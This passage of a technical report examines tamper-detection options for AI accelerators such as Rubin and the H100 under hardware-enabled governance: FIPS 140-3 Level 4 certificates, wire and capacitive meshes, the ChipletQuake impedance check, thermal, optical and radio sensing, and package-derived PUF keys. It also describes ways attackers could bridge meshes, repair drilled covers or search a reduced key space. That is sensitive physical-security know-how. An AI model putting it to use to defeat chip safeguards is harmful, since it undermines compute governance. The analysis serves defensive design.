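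Both accelerators would also need voltage sensors inside the package, because their voltage regulators are on the circuit board, where the owner can alter them. Protection against overheating is easier, since GPUs already slow down or shut off when they get too hot.

Rubin and the H100 would both fail Level 4 because neither has a detection envelope. A mesh in Rubin's lid would cover only the top, but the envelope also has to close around the edges and across the underside, where the package's power and data contacts pass through. The H100 has no lid to hold a mesh, and any layer between the dies and the cooler would have to conduct heat far better than the epoxy in the calculation above.

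The fuses that hold each GPU's identity key are another problem. They keep the key for years without power, but the Level 4 response circuit must work whenever an unencrypted key is present. The package would therefore need a battery from the day the factory programmes the key, including months in a warehouse, or would have to store the key in another form.

The standard allows a module to respond to overheating or abnormal voltage by shutting down, so a failed coolant pump need not permanently disable an accelerator. But if the tamper envelope signals an intrusion, the module must erase its keys, even if the alarm is false.

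### Products that have reached Level 4

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at Level 4 in April 2025, sold by IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. Four certificates fit their count:

- IBM's 4769 coprocessor, which sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists at Level 4. (sec-certs is a public database of security certificates.)
- The same card with different firmware, in NIST's *Certificate #4553* (2023).
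- IBM's newer 4770, in NIST's *Certificate #4558*.
- Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, which sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* dates to May 2021.

All four certificates are under FIPS 140-2, the previous standard. Under NIST's transition rule, every FIPS 140-2 certificate became historical no later than 21 September 2026, so none of the four is active today. The change was scheduled and did not result from any newly discovered weakness. Agencies should not buy a product with a historical certificate for new projects, though they may decide to keep using one they already have.

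IBM is seeking replacements, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows two versions of the 4770 still under review on 30 November 2026. Private Machines received a FIPS 140-3 certificate for the ENFORCER R2 on 9 November, 14 months after it joined the review queue. The R2 may well be at Level 4, like its predecessor, but NIST's list does not give its level. It appears to be the only product from either company that could have an active Level 4 certificate.

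None of these certificates gives a power figure, but the hardware gives a rough indication. IBM's two models are PCIe cards, and a PCIe slot can supply at most 75 watts to a card without a separate power cable. Rubin's two power settings are 24 and 31 times that. The ENFORCER R1 is a larger, standalone enclosure around a computer. Its hardware version codes match the names of compact Supermicro server boards, whose processors dissipate between a few tens of watts and about 110. If it does contain one of these boards, Private Machines has sealed a general-purpose server inside a Level 4 boundary, which is encouraging for flexHEG. But the server gives off perhaps a twentieth of Rubin's heat, and its enclosure has much more surface area to dissipate it.

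### What a certificate leaves open

ISO/IEC warns that conformity with the standard is not enough to ensure that a module is secure. Laboratories follow set test methods, which NIST describes as a way to make results objective and consistent across laboratories. This makes products easier to compare, but a laboratory testing against fixed requirements does not try to break in by any means available. An attacker with a state laboratory could buy dozens of samples, spend years on them and build new equipment. O'Gara and colleagues want governance hardware to withstand attackers potentially up to that level.

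Nobody has publicly broken the Level 4 devices that Petrie and Aarne counted. But IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their enclosures work, as is common in hardware security, so outsiders cannot judge the designs. Such secrecy would be a particular problem for flexHEG, which is supposed to be open enough for rival states to check.

Petrie and Aarne also mention that an older IBM coprocessor was broken. The best-known case is the IBM 4758, whose hardware had a Level 4 certificate. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from it without touching the enclosure, by sending commands that its banking software permitted. The certificate covered the hardware and the lowest layers of firmware, but not the software with the flaw. An accelerator runs far more software than a bank's coprocessor and has far more external connections, so a sound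 envelope would be little evidence that an attacker couldn't bypass it through the pins.

Another government may not accept a US certificate. Each authority chooses which cryptographic functions to approve, and ISO/IEC cautions that conformity does not imply mutual acceptance of products. Two states with a treaty on AI training would probably want to test the hardware themselves, or agree on a laboratory that both trust.

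The standard also protects only part of what a governance scheme needs. Its definition of a compromise includes replacing a public key, so it covers an owner who tries to substitute the key that checks licences. But it does not cover the meter that counts computation or the circuit that slows an unlicensed chip, because these are not cryptographic functions. An accelerator could meet Level 4 by erasing its keys when someone drilled into it, yet keep computing at full speed. A governance standard would also have to require that the accelerator cannot do useful work once its keys are erased.

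## Sensors in the lid, underfill and substrate

Neither Rubin nor the H100 has the detection envelope that FIPS 140-3 requires at Level 4. An engineer adding one would probably start with a mesh, since most existing envelopes use meshes.

### How a mesh detects an intruder

The simplest mesh is one long wire that winds back and forth over the area it protects. Miki, Nagata and colleagues (2020), in *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices*, built one into the back of a small test chip. They thinned the chip to 40 micrometres, etched a winding groove into its back and filled the groove with copper. The copper line is 15 micrometres wide and 10 micrometres thick, with 10-micrometre gaps between turns. Vertical connections through the silicon join the ends of the line to circuits on the front.

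A driver on the front sends a current of less than 150 billionths of an ampere along the line. Because the far end connects to ground, the voltage at the near end stays low while the line is intact. If someone cuts the line, the current stops and the voltage rises to the supply level. A latch, a circuit that records a single event, then changes state and raises the alarm. The detector takes up 0.0025% of the chip's area, and it responded immediately when the researchers cut the copper with a laser.

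This detector checks only that current can flow, so an attacker could connect a conductor around the section they want to remove and keep the current flowing. Miki and colleagues propose placing dummy lines between the turns and holding them at the supply voltage, so that the alarm goes off if the added conductor touches one. An active mesh is harder to defeat because its circuit sends random signals through the lines and checks that they arrive correctly. In *Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor for Nanometer-Scale Delayering and Tamper Detection in Semiconductor Packages*, Hasan and ElKabbash (2026) describe active meshes as the state of the art but warn that a sophisticated attacker with a focused ion beam may still remove, rebuild or bypass one.

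The detector also does nothing without power. Miki and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the attacks they worry about work only while the chip is running, and the detector will find a cut line as soon as the power returns. That is reasonable for a chip whose secrets an attacker can reach only during a computation. But an accelerator's identity key stays in its fuses when the power is off, so an attacker might try to read the fuses without ever switching the chip back on.

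A capacitive mesh measures stored charge instead of current. The charge that two conductors separated by an insulator hold at a given voltage depends partly on what else is nearby. In *Si Substrate Backside*, Nagata and Miki (2024) describe a sensor of this kind made from copper stripes in a second piece of silicon, which they bonded to the back of a chip. In each cycle, the circuit charges the stripes to the supply voltage, then drains them at a constant rate. It compares the falling voltage with a reference at regular intervals and counts the resulting pulses. The count is constant in normal conditions. A nearby tool changes the capacitance, and therefore the count, even before it touches anything. If the tool cuts the line, the count falls to its lowest value and stays there. Nagata and Miki built the layer of copper stripes, but the detector signals they show are simulated.

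Early warning would give the response circuit more time to erase the keys. But on an accelerator, the largest object near the sensor is the metal cold plate, and a technician who put it back slightly differently might change the reading as much as an attacker would.

### A worked example

A full cut is easy to detect at any size of mesh. Subtler damage is much harder, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a mesh covers a layer 100 millimetres square, somewhat larger than AMD's MI300X package, with copper lines 50 micrometres wide and gaps of the same width. Each turn of the line then takes up 100 micrometres, so the length of the line is

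0.1 m × 0.1 m ÷ 0.0001 m = 100 m.

The resistance of a wire is the resistivity of its material times its length, divided by its cross-section. If the copper is 10 micrometres thick, this gives

(1.72 × 10⁻⁸ × 100) ÷ (50 × 10⁻⁶ × 10 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3,400 ohms.

An attacker who bridges one centimetre of the line with a good conductor lowers the resistance by about a third of an ohm, or one part in 10,000. Measuring such a change is not difficult in itself. But copper's resistance also rises by about 0.39% for each degree of warming, so a temperature change of

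0.0001 ÷ 0.0039 ≈ 0.026 degrees

has an effect of the same size. If the package warms by 40 degrees between idling and full load, the resistance rises by about 16%, some 1,600 times the effect of the attack. A circuit that reads the resistance of a single line therefore can't tell the attack from ordinary warming.

The usual remedy is a differential measurement. The designer splits the line into two 50-metre traces, lays them side by side and connects them in series. The circuit applies a voltage across the pair and measures the voltage at the midpoint, which stays the same when both traces warm equally. If an attacker bridges a centimetre of one trace, that trace's resistance falls by 0.02%. With one volt across the pair, the midpoint voltage then shifts by about 50 microvolts, which a good amplifier can detect.

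However, the two traces never have exactly the same temperature. If one edge of the package is 20 degrees warmer than the opposite edge, neighbouring lines differ by 0.02 degrees. A layout that always puts the first trace on the warmer side would then produce a signal about 40% as large as the attack's, even with nobody touching the package. Laying the traces in the order A, B, B, A cancels an even slope in temperature, but a GPU's hot spots create uneven slopes that move with its workload. The section on false alarms covers how much drift an alarm threshold has to tolerate.

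A designer can also divide the mesh into shorter segments. Bridging one centimetre of a one-metre segment changes its resistance by 1%, as much as 2.6 degrees of warming would. But a hundred segments need a hundred sets of connections, or switches that connect the detector to each segment in turn.

A small hole barely changes a line's resistance unless it cuts right through the line. Removing half the width of a line for 25 micrometres adds as much resistance as another 25 micrometres of line, an increase of one part in four million. In practice, the mesh therefore detects a hole only when it severs a line. In this example, a round hole centred on a gap could be almost 150 micrometres across without severing a line, since it could take in the whole gap and most of the line on each side. Finer lines or a second layer of lines would reduce this limit. The patent *Tamper respondent sensor and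 enclosure* describes a plastic film with lines on both sides, where the lines on one side cover the gaps on the other.

### Which faces a mesh could cover

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a tamper-detecting mesh on an AI accelerator. The nearest evidence comes from test chips, security products that run much cooler than accelerators, and patents, which describe a design but do not show that it works. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues complain in *ToSHI*, a survey of multi-die package security, that packaging research focuses on reliability and barely addresses security. The IEEE Electronics Packaging Society's *Security Initiative Update* recommends intrusion sensors against physical tampering. Its roadmap projects only simple shielded packages by 2025, and versions designed to resist physical attacks by 2030.

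| Face | What a mesh would compete with | Closest thing built |
|---|---|---|
| Lid | Heat flow to the cooler | Mesh enclosures around circuit boards |
| Sides and underfill | Solder bumps and wiring between dies | Mesh film around a whole board, but nothing in the underfill |
| Substrate | Power and data connections | Designs in patents |
| Front of each die | Power wiring | Commercial shields on older chips |
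| Back of each die | Heat flow to the cooler | Copper mesh on a 12 mm² test chip |

A mesh in the lid would detect a drill coming from above. It would also detect removal of the lid if its wiring ran through the rim into the substrate, because lifting the lid would break the connection. Rubin's lid is metal and has liquid metal on top, so the mesh would need electrical insulation on both sides. Most electrical insulators conduct heat poorly, which could rule out a mesh directly above the dies. A designer might instead put the mesh only in the cooler parts of the lid and give the dies meshes of their own.

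Makers of security modules already cover whole circuit boards in this way. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which a battery-powered circuit constantly checks the cover. IBM's 4767 coprocessor has a mesh along with voltage and temperature sensors. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anti-Tamper Radio* that IBM needs many intricate manufacturing steps and intensive quality control to make its modules. An accelerator package must also let out two kilowatts of heat, which these enclosures don't have to do.

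**The sides and underfill.** The sides make up about 12% of the MI300X's outer surface, and a flexible mesh could wrap around them. The material just inside them is harder to monitor. On many packages, a hard resin called mould compound fills the spaces between the dies.

*Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*, by Biswas, Varshney and colleagues, shows what a sensor between the GPU and its memory would have to detect. They removed the mould compound there from an NVIDIA Tesla P100, an early data-centre GPU with HBM beside the compute die, exposed the interposer underneath and reported no damage. They could not expose the bumps under the dies because the gaps were too narrow. The wiring that carries data between the GPU and its memory runs through the part of the interposer they exposed, and on Blackwell that data is very probably unencrypted. Reading the wires would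 take more than exposing the interposer's surface, but the experiment suggests that removing the mould compound alone would not cause the chip to fail.

A mesh would be very hard to put inside the underfill, which flows as a liquid between thousands of bumps that must not touch one another. Capacitive electrodes on the surface of the interposer, in the gaps between dies, are more plausible. Mould compound stores roughly three or four times as much charge as air in the same electric field, so removing it should change the capacitance by a large amount. This is only a possibility in principle, and the electrodes would take up space next to some of the densest wiring in the package.

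**The substrate.** A mesh in the substrate would detect drilling from below, but it would need an opening around every power and data connection. It would also have to share the space between the openings with wiring and the broad sheets of copper that distribute power. A drill that followed one of the many parallel power connections upwards might miss the mesh, and the accelerator could probably run without that connection. The board beneath the package would have to provide some of the protection, or a larger enclosure would have to surround both the package and the board.

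Patents have described protection for this face for decades. *Security module system, apparatus and process* (2002) lists an earlier design with grids of electrodes above and below a die. *Embedded package security tamper mesh* describes a design that combines wiring in the substrate with bond wires, the thin metal loops that connect many ordinary chips to their packages. The accelerators' dies lie face down on solder bumps and have no bond wires, so only the substrate wiring would carry over.

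Companies have the most experience protecting **the front of each die**. The patent *System for preventing tampering with integrated circuit* describes a fixed mesh of power and ground wires over the circuits, combined with an active mesh in another layer. Thales' product *Active Shield* adds a monitored metal mesh to a customer's chip design. Thales lists it as proven in silicon on manufacturing processes down to 65 nanometres, many generations behind those used for current accelerators.

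On an accelerator, a mesh on the front of a die would compete with power delivery for space in the upper metal layers. A package that uses 2,300 watts at about one volt draws more than 2,000 amperes, and nearly all of that current has to pass through those layers. The mesh would also be on the less exposed side of the die, which faces the interposer. An attacker would generally have to detach the die to reach that side, which would cut off the die's power.

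**The back of each die.** Only silicon separates the back of a die from its transistors, so this face matters most against an attack from above. The mesh that Miki and colleagues built covered a chip of 4 by 3 millimetres. By the arithmetic above, the same pattern on one of Rubin's compute dies, at about 800 square millimetres, would be 32 metres long and have a resistance of 3,700 ohms. A detector could handle those values, but 32 metres of fine copper line is harder to make without a break than the half metre in the original mesh. The gaps between the lines are too narrow for standard probe needles, whose tips are more than 30 micrometres wide, but not for a focused ion beam.

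The French research institute CEA-Leti developed another shield for the back of the chip. Its *Shielding chip backsides from physical attacks* describes a winding metal line between two layers of polymer, one of them opaque to infrared light. *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips* adds deliberate weak points that make the die break if someone grinds it thinner. These work without power, so they could help when a mesh has none. In a thesis at the Technical University of Berlin, Amini used a coating on the back of the chip and light detectors inside it, without a mesh. Measurements confirmed that removing the coating changes the current from the detectors.

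Even if both compute dies had a perfect mesh, the HBM stacks would still need their own meshes, which the memory manufacturers would have to build. Meshes on the dies also would not protect the interposer between them.

### ChipletQuake

The interposer and the neighbouring dies can be monitored through wiring that already connects them. All the dies in a package draw current from a shared power delivery network of voltage regulators, copper planes, capacitors, bumps and wires. The impedance of this network, its opposition to current at each frequency, depends on everything attached to it. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) cites earlier work in which almost any probing or polishing of a chiplet, or even a scratch on its surface, changed the impedance.

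Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025), in *ChipletQuake*, use this effect to let one trusted die check the rest of the package. The trusted die contains 32 monitoring blocks, each with two parts. An actuator, made of ordinary logic gates, draws current in pulses at a chosen frequency. A sensor measures how long a signal takes to pass through a chain of gates, which gets longer when the supply voltage dips. The check goes as follows:

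1. A verifier picks a random combination of actuators, sensors and frequencies.
2. The actuators pulse at each frequency, making the voltage ripple across the shared network.
3. The sensors record the ripple, whose size depends on the impedance.
4. The verifier compares the recording with a reference for the same combination, taken when the package was known to be sound.

The random choice makes it harder for an attacker to record a good answer and replay it later. The frequencies also matter. At low frequencies, the impedance depends mostly on the regulators and the circuit board, which an accelerator's owner can change, while at very high frequencies it depends mostly on the interposer and the dies.

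Monfared and colleagues tested the method on an AMD Virtex UltraScale+ VU37P, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user can rewire after manufacture. Its package has three logic dies and HBM on a silicon interposer, so it is much closer in structure to an accelerator than any other device on which researchers have tried a tamper sensor. Sensors on the first die distinguished three circuits on the second. They also detected a change in the layout of a circuit on the third, more distant die, and a small malicious addition to an encryption circuit.

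The test most relevant to a tamper boundary concerned the interposer. The researchers compared two versions of the same circuit, one using 129 of the interposer's lines between the first two dies and the other using 133. They took 1,000 recordings of each and applied Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

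Here x̄ is the average of a set of recordings, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of recordings. The researchers counted a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a real difference. Comparisons between the two versions passed that threshold at some frequencies, while comparisons between repeated recordings of the unchanged version stayed within it.

This result is promising, but the researchers did not physically alter the interposer. They emulated tampering by reprogramming the FPGA, which also changes the circuits that drive the extra lines from the dies, so the sensors may have responded partly to those changes. A probe on an existing wire, or a hole in the resin beside it, might have a larger or smaller effect. The experiments also did not include tampering with the HBM.

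The threshold of 4.5 is also less strict than it sounds. With 1,000 recordings of each version and equal scatter, t reaches 4.5 when the averages differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The method is therefore sensitive to small changes of every kind, including a warmer room or an older capacitor. The repeated recordings show that the readings were stable during the experiment, but not that they would remain stable over the years an accelerator has to stay in service.

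A GPU's power use swings by hundreds of watts as it works, which could hide the ripple. A GPU could run the check at startup, before it takes on any work, but would then have no protection between checks. The manufacturer would also need a set of reference recordings for every package, stored on the chip or with a remote verifier, and might have to repeat some of them after soldering the package to its board. Neither problem looks impossible to solve. The blocks use only digital logic, so a GPU designer could include them without new packaging steps, which is a considerable advantage over a mesh.

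### Heat, light and radio

GPUs already have temperature sensors, and a package that someone has opened loses heat differently. Chancel, Toulemont and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sensors could detect this change in *Using Embedded Temperature Sensors to Detect Package Tampering*. They measured how quickly six microcontrollers, small processors for everyday devices, warmed in the first fraction of a second after power-up. After a specialist company opened the back of the package, removing a built-in metal heat spreader, the chips warmed between 1.82 and 5.33 times as fast. Opening the front made very little difference.

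Intact chips varied too, from 1.4 to 3.1 degrees per second, so each would need its own reference value. The researchers then tried to hide the opening with a removable copper heatsink. With the best of three sizes, one chip had an estimated 91% chance of passing the check and another had practically none. An attacker would therefore need luck or enough chips to practise on, which an accelerator's owner might have. The check would also be less reliable on an accelerator because most of the heat leaves through a cooler that the owner supplies and can adjust.

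Hasan and ElKabbash propose an optical sensor instead. A small laser inside the package shines at a shallow angle onto a thin transparent layer, and the reflected beam shifts sideways by an amount that depends on the layer's thickness. In their simulations, the beam moved 5.3 nanometres for each nanometre of material removed. A detector that can locate the beam to within 150 nanometres could detect the loss of about 28 nanometres of material, far less than any drill or grinder would remove. The simulated readings were also stable over a wide temperature range.

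They argue that a mesh protects only the area it covers and that their sensor could monitor a larger area. But each beam tests only the spot where it reflects, so the package would need many beams, each with its own detector. Narrow holes had to be deeper than wide ones before the shift became noticeable. Nobody has built the sensor, and an accelerator has little room above its dies for lasers, detectors and a clear path between them.

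Radio sensing has had much more testing, though in far larger enclosures. Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside a closed metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the signal. In an empty case, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick inserted 16 millimetres. In a running server, with its fans and changing temperatures, it reliably detected a needle one millimetre thick inserted 40 millimetres, over ten days.

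The original system used a band of radio frequencies 7 gigahertz wide, which is inconvenient. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the band in a desktop computer case. With the full band, they detected a thin needle at all 250 positions they tested, but with 20 megahertz they missed it at 77% of them. The case also held a panel of 64 small reflectors that can change how the waves bounce, and the panel's setting stayed fixed during these tests. When the researchers varied the setting at the same frequency, random settings gave miss rates between 36 and 70%. Changing the settings unpredictably also makes it harder for an attacker to send a false signal that hides the needle.

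An accelerator package has almost no empty space for such waves to cross. The waves in Staat and colleagues' experiments were 3 to 14 centimetres long, while the MI300X package is 4.9 millimetres thick and full of silicon, copper and resin. The system detected the needle in the empty box only after it had gone in more than three times the thickness of that package. Shorter waves would fit better, but the metal would still block or reflect them within a very short distance. Radio sensing is better suited to a server tray, where it could monitor the air around several accelerators and make it harder to bring a tool near any of them.

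## Keys derived from the package itself

An attacker who unplugs the accelerator has plenty of time to read a key stored in fuses. With an enclosure that has a physical unclonable function (PUF), the chip computes the key at each startup from measurements of the enclosure instead of storing it. Drilling into the enclosure would change those measurements.

However, the most common kind of PUF, which uses the fast memory on a processor die (SRAM), does not protect a package. When SRAM powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors. The pattern differs from die to die but is nearly the same at every startup, so a chip can derive a key from it.

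The SRAM pattern identifies the die but depends only on the transistors in that memory, so the chip still derives the correct key after an attacker removes the lid or taps the wiring between a compute die and its HBM. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* therefore describes SRAM PUFs as neither tamper-evident nor able to protect the components around them. To protect a package, the chip has to measure something that an attacker must break through.

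### From measurements to a key

The chip derives its key in four steps:

1. It measures a property that varies randomly, such as the capacitance at many points in a coating.
2. It converts each measurement into a few bits by dividing the possible values into numbered intervals.
3. It corrects the bits that differ from those recorded at the factory.
4. It hashes the corrected bits, which scrambles them into a key of fixed length.

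Correction is necessary because no two measurements are exactly alike, and a single wrong bit would produce a completely different key. The usual method is the code-offset construction, which Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, describe in a general form. Let x be the string of bits measured at the factory. The chip picks a random codeword c from an error-correcting code, a set of strings different enough from one another that a decoder can repair a damaged one. It then stores

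w = x ⊕ c,

where ⊕ means adding each pair of bits without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The string w is called helper data, and it can be public. At a later startup the chip measures y = x ⊕ e, where e marks the bits that have changed. It computes

w ⊕ y = c ⊕ e,

which is the codeword with the same errors. The decoder finds c, and w ⊕ c gives back x.

The simplest code repeats one bit five times, so its only codewords are 00000 and 11111. Suppose x is 10110 and the chip picks 11111. The helper data is then 01001. If a later measurement gives 10010, with the third bit wrong, adding the helper data gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the decoder chooses 11111, and the chip recovers 10110.

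This code is too weak for a real key. If each measured bit is wrong 5% of the time, a group of five fails when at least three bits are wrong:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

A 128-bit key needs 128 groups, and the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − 0.00116)¹²⁸ ≈ 14%.

About one startup in seven would therefore produce the wrong key. Maringer and Hiller give typical targets of one failure in a million or even a billion. Repetition alone would need 19 copies of each bit to reach one in a million, so a 128-bit key would require 2,432 measured bits. Designers use more efficient codes, such as BCH and polar codes, which spread the redundancy over long blocks.

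### What the helper data reveals

In the example, anyone who reads the helper data 01001 knows that x is either 01001 or 10110, because there are only two codewords. Four of the five measured bits are no longer secret. In general, the key can contain no more secret bits than it takes to specify a codeword, and hashing cannot restore the secrecy lost through the helper data.

The remaining bit is fully secret only if the measurements are unbiased. Suppose that each measured bit has a 60% chance of being 1, and the helper data is 00001. Then x is either 00001 or 11110, and 11110 is more than three times as likely. An attacker who guesses 11110 will be right 77% of the time.

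Step 2 often needs its own helper data, which records where each measurement fell within its interval so that later measurements near a boundary are assigned to the correct interval. When intervals have different widths, these offsets can follow different patterns, which give clues about the secret. Maringer and Hiller avoid this by recording a relative position instead. If a value is higher than 30% of the values expected in its interval, the chip records 0.3. In every interval, the record is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so it reveals nothing about which interval the measurement fell in.

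### A coating, a cover and a box of glitter

Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues (2006), in *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings*, sprayed a hard, opaque coating onto a chip and measured it with sensors in the chip's top metal layer. *Secure Physical Enclosures* describes a larger version, a cover that goes around a whole circuit board and is made by the ordinary process for flexible circuits. Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues (2025), in *Glitter PUF*, filled a closed box with clear resin and glitter and photographed the mixture from inside the box.

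| | Coating | Cover | Glitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random material | Titanium dioxide and titanium nitride particles in aluminophosphate | Copper lines in plastic film | Glitter in resin |
| Measurements | 30 capacitances | 128 differences in capacitance | Camera pictures |
| Key material | 45 to 66 bits after correction | About 530 bits before correction | 256-bit hash |
| Errors when intact | Fewer than 4 of 90 bits | At most 0.1% of measurements at room temperature | Few segments of the picture |
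| Damage tested | Ion-beam pits 0.1 mm wide | Drill holes from 0.3 mm | Drill holes from 0.1 mm |

The particles in the coating store different amounts of charge than the material around them, so each sensor's capacitance depends on which particles happen to lie above it. Across 36 chips, the capacitance varied about 19 times as much as repeated measurements of the same sensor. *Information-theoretic analysis of capacitive physical unclonable functions* shows that smaller particles make the coating more random, but that the chip can extract fewer bits from it when measurements are noisy.

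Tuyls and colleagues used an ion beam to make two pits in the coating, each only a quarter of the way through. The beam also left ions in the material, which changed the readings of several sensors. In all, 14 of the 90 bits changed, far more than the error-correcting code could correct.

However, an attacker who can also read the damaged measurement has far fewer keys to try. Tuyls and colleagues estimate that about 2⁵¹ candidates would remain for a design large enough to give a 128-bit key. A computer that tested a billion keys a second would need 26 days to try them all. A thousand such computers would need less than 40 minutes, and an owner of AI accelerators has plenty of computing power.

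The cover has two layers of 16 copper electrodes that cross each other over an area 140 millimetres square. The circuit sends opposite signals into two neighbouring electrodes and measures what arrives at an electrode in the other layer. The capacitances are nearly equal, so the signals almost cancel, leaving only the difference caused by manufacturing variation, which is typically about 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of the capacitance.

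The researchers measured 115 covers and drilled into several of them. A 0.3-millimetre hole cut at least one electrode in each layer and spoiled at least 23 of the 128 measurements. They then tried to repair the damage with very thin copper wire. The repair left 18 measurements wrong for a 5-millimetre hole but only 8 for a 0.3-millimetre hole, few enough that an attacker with the other measurements could search for the missing part of the key.

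A separate check of the total capacitances would have detected both repairs, but that check is an ordinary alarm, which works only if the attacker has not disabled it. On the other hand, a 0.3-millimetre hole may be too small for an attacker to reach anything useful. The researchers also made the 5-millimetre repair easier by reconnecting the inner electrodes before they mounted the cover.

The same group had introduced a batteryless envelope in 2018 that wraps around the whole board but needs a custom manufacturing process. Garb, Obermaier and Ferres later designed FORTRESS, a complete security module with this type of envelope and a dedicated sensor chip, along with a plan for shipping it safely.

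A wide-angle camera surrounded by small lights photographs reflections from the glitter, and the device derives a key from the most stable parts of the picture. Moeskops and colleagues conclude that the system detects a 0.1-millimetre hole, made with their smallest drill. That result is doubtful because they also report that a picture taken before drilling matched the reference about as poorly as one taken afterwards. With one of their settings, the share of correct segments dropped sharply only once the hole reached about 1 millimetre.

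*Enclosure-PUF*, a talk at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, proposed measuring how radio waves travel through a whole computer. Glitter and radio-wave measurements suit an open enclosure better than a filled package.

### How much a hole must destroy

Error correction also helps attackers. If a hole spoils a few measurements, the attacker can read the rest and let the decoder fill in the gaps, just as the chip does with ordinary noise. Maringer and Hiller calculated how many measurements a design needs to prevent this. Their main case is an attacker who makes one small hole and taps the wire that carries the measurements to the key generator. For a design with very many measurements, the largest key that stays secret is

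key bits = n × I × p,

where n is the number of measurements, I is the number of reliable bits in each and p is the fraction that the hole spoils. The chip can count on keeping secret only what the hole destroyed.

In the 2018 envelope, a hole spoils 23 of 128 measurements, or 18%. At three bits per measurement, a 128-bit key would need at least

128 ÷ (3 × 0.18) ≈ 237 measurements.

Real designs need more, because the formula is exact only for very long codes. Maringer and Hiller put the minimum at 459 and show that 1,400 would be enough. Those 1,400 would also be enough against an attacker with better equipment who can repeat the measurements without limit, if the extra holes needed for that attack spoil 36% of them.

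The 140-millimetre cover provides only 128 measurements. Once temperature is allowed for, each yields about 4.2 bits, so the formula gives a limit of 23 × 4.2 ≈ 96 secret bits, and the true figure for such a short code is lower. The design therefore falls short of the usual standard, although 96 bits are still very hard to guess. Maringer and Hiller also prove that one previously published implementation must either leak secrets through its helper data or be insecure in some other way.

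### Objections and replies

One objection is that measuring the enclosure takes time. The cover's circuit needs 0.38 seconds to measure everything ten times, which reduces noise, but this delay hardly matters when a server starts. The glitter system averages 20 pictures, each typically exposed for 20 to 55 seconds, so it takes about 7 to 18 minutes. Its designers accept this only for a prototype and expect brighter lights to shorten it. An attacker might break in between measurements while the device is running, so the cover's circuit alternates the measurements with a much faster test for cut or short-circuited electrodes.

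A more serious objection is that the key exists as ordinary bits once the chip has computed it. Tuyls and colleagues reply that the chip should compute the key only when needed and delete it afterwards. An accelerator could do this with its identity key, which it needs only to start up and sign reports. But the keys that encrypt its traffic and the model weights in HBM must stay available while it runs, and a PUF cannot protect these from someone who breaks in while the power is on. The accelerator would also need a way to detect the break-in, and enough stored energy to finish erasing its secrets if the attacker cuts the power.

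The key's value also depends on what it is used for. In *Secure Physical Enclosures*, the device can use it to decrypt its own firmware. If every accelerator of one model runs the same firmware, an attacker who obtains a readable copy from one of them doesn't need the keys to the others. They could open a second package, destroy its key and try to load the copy. A key that gives each accelerator its own identity is more useful, because nobody can replace it with a copy from another chip. The cover's design allows for this by combining the PUF key with a secret inside the processor.

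Even then, as with zeroization, losing the key stops an owner who has openly abandoned the rules only if the compute dies are designed not to work without it.

Because materials age, a manufacturer may want to measure an old enclosure again and issue new helper data. FORTRESS includes this ability, called re-enrollment, but an owner could misuse it by drilling a hole and then enrolling the damaged package as if it were new. The chip should therefore allow re-enrollment only while it can still compute the old key, and perhaps only with the manufacturer's permission.

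### On a hot, filled package

The tested cover is 140 millimetres square, which is larger than an accelerator package, so the difficulty is getting enough measurements from a smaller area. With N electrodes in each layer, a cover provides N²/2 measurements, and a small hole that cuts one electrode in each layer spoils only about 1.5N of them. Doubling N from 16 to 32 quadruples the number of measurements but only about doubles the number spoiled.

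In Maringer and Hiller's minimum design, the hole spoils about 83 of the 459 measurements. A cover would need about 56 electrodes per layer, and nearly 1,600 measurements, for one hole to spoil that many. At the present cover's speed, with the same averaging, a full set of measurements would take about five seconds. On a package 100 millimetres square, the typical random difference would shrink from about 30 femtofarads to 6, while the averaged noise in the existing circuit is about 0.5. Such a cover looks possible, though it would leave less room for drift.

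Heat is a much bigger problem. The cover is 0.243 millimetres thick, and 0.129 millimetres of that is plastic. Plastics of this type conduct about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If a package spread 1,800 watts perfectly evenly over a 100-millimetre square, the temperature difference across the plastic would be

1,800 × 0.000129 ÷ (0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 116°C.

Directly above the dies, where most of the heat flows, it would be several times greater. This kind of cover therefore can't go between an accelerator and its cold plate. It could enclose the cold plate too, but then it would no longer be part of the package. The researchers also tested the working cover only from −20 to 60°C, and GPU dies often run hotter than that.

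The cover does suit a crowded package in one respect, because grounded copper layers on both sides shield its electrodes from nearby objects. Unlike the capacitive mesh described earlier, the cover should therefore give the same reading after a technician removes the cold plate and puts it back in a slightly different position.

A coating would suit a filled package better, since it works in direct contact with the silicon. But Tuyls and colleagues put theirs on the front of the chip, which in an accelerator faces down towards the interposer, and they left open how to protect the back. A coating over the backs of the dies would also have to let their heat through.

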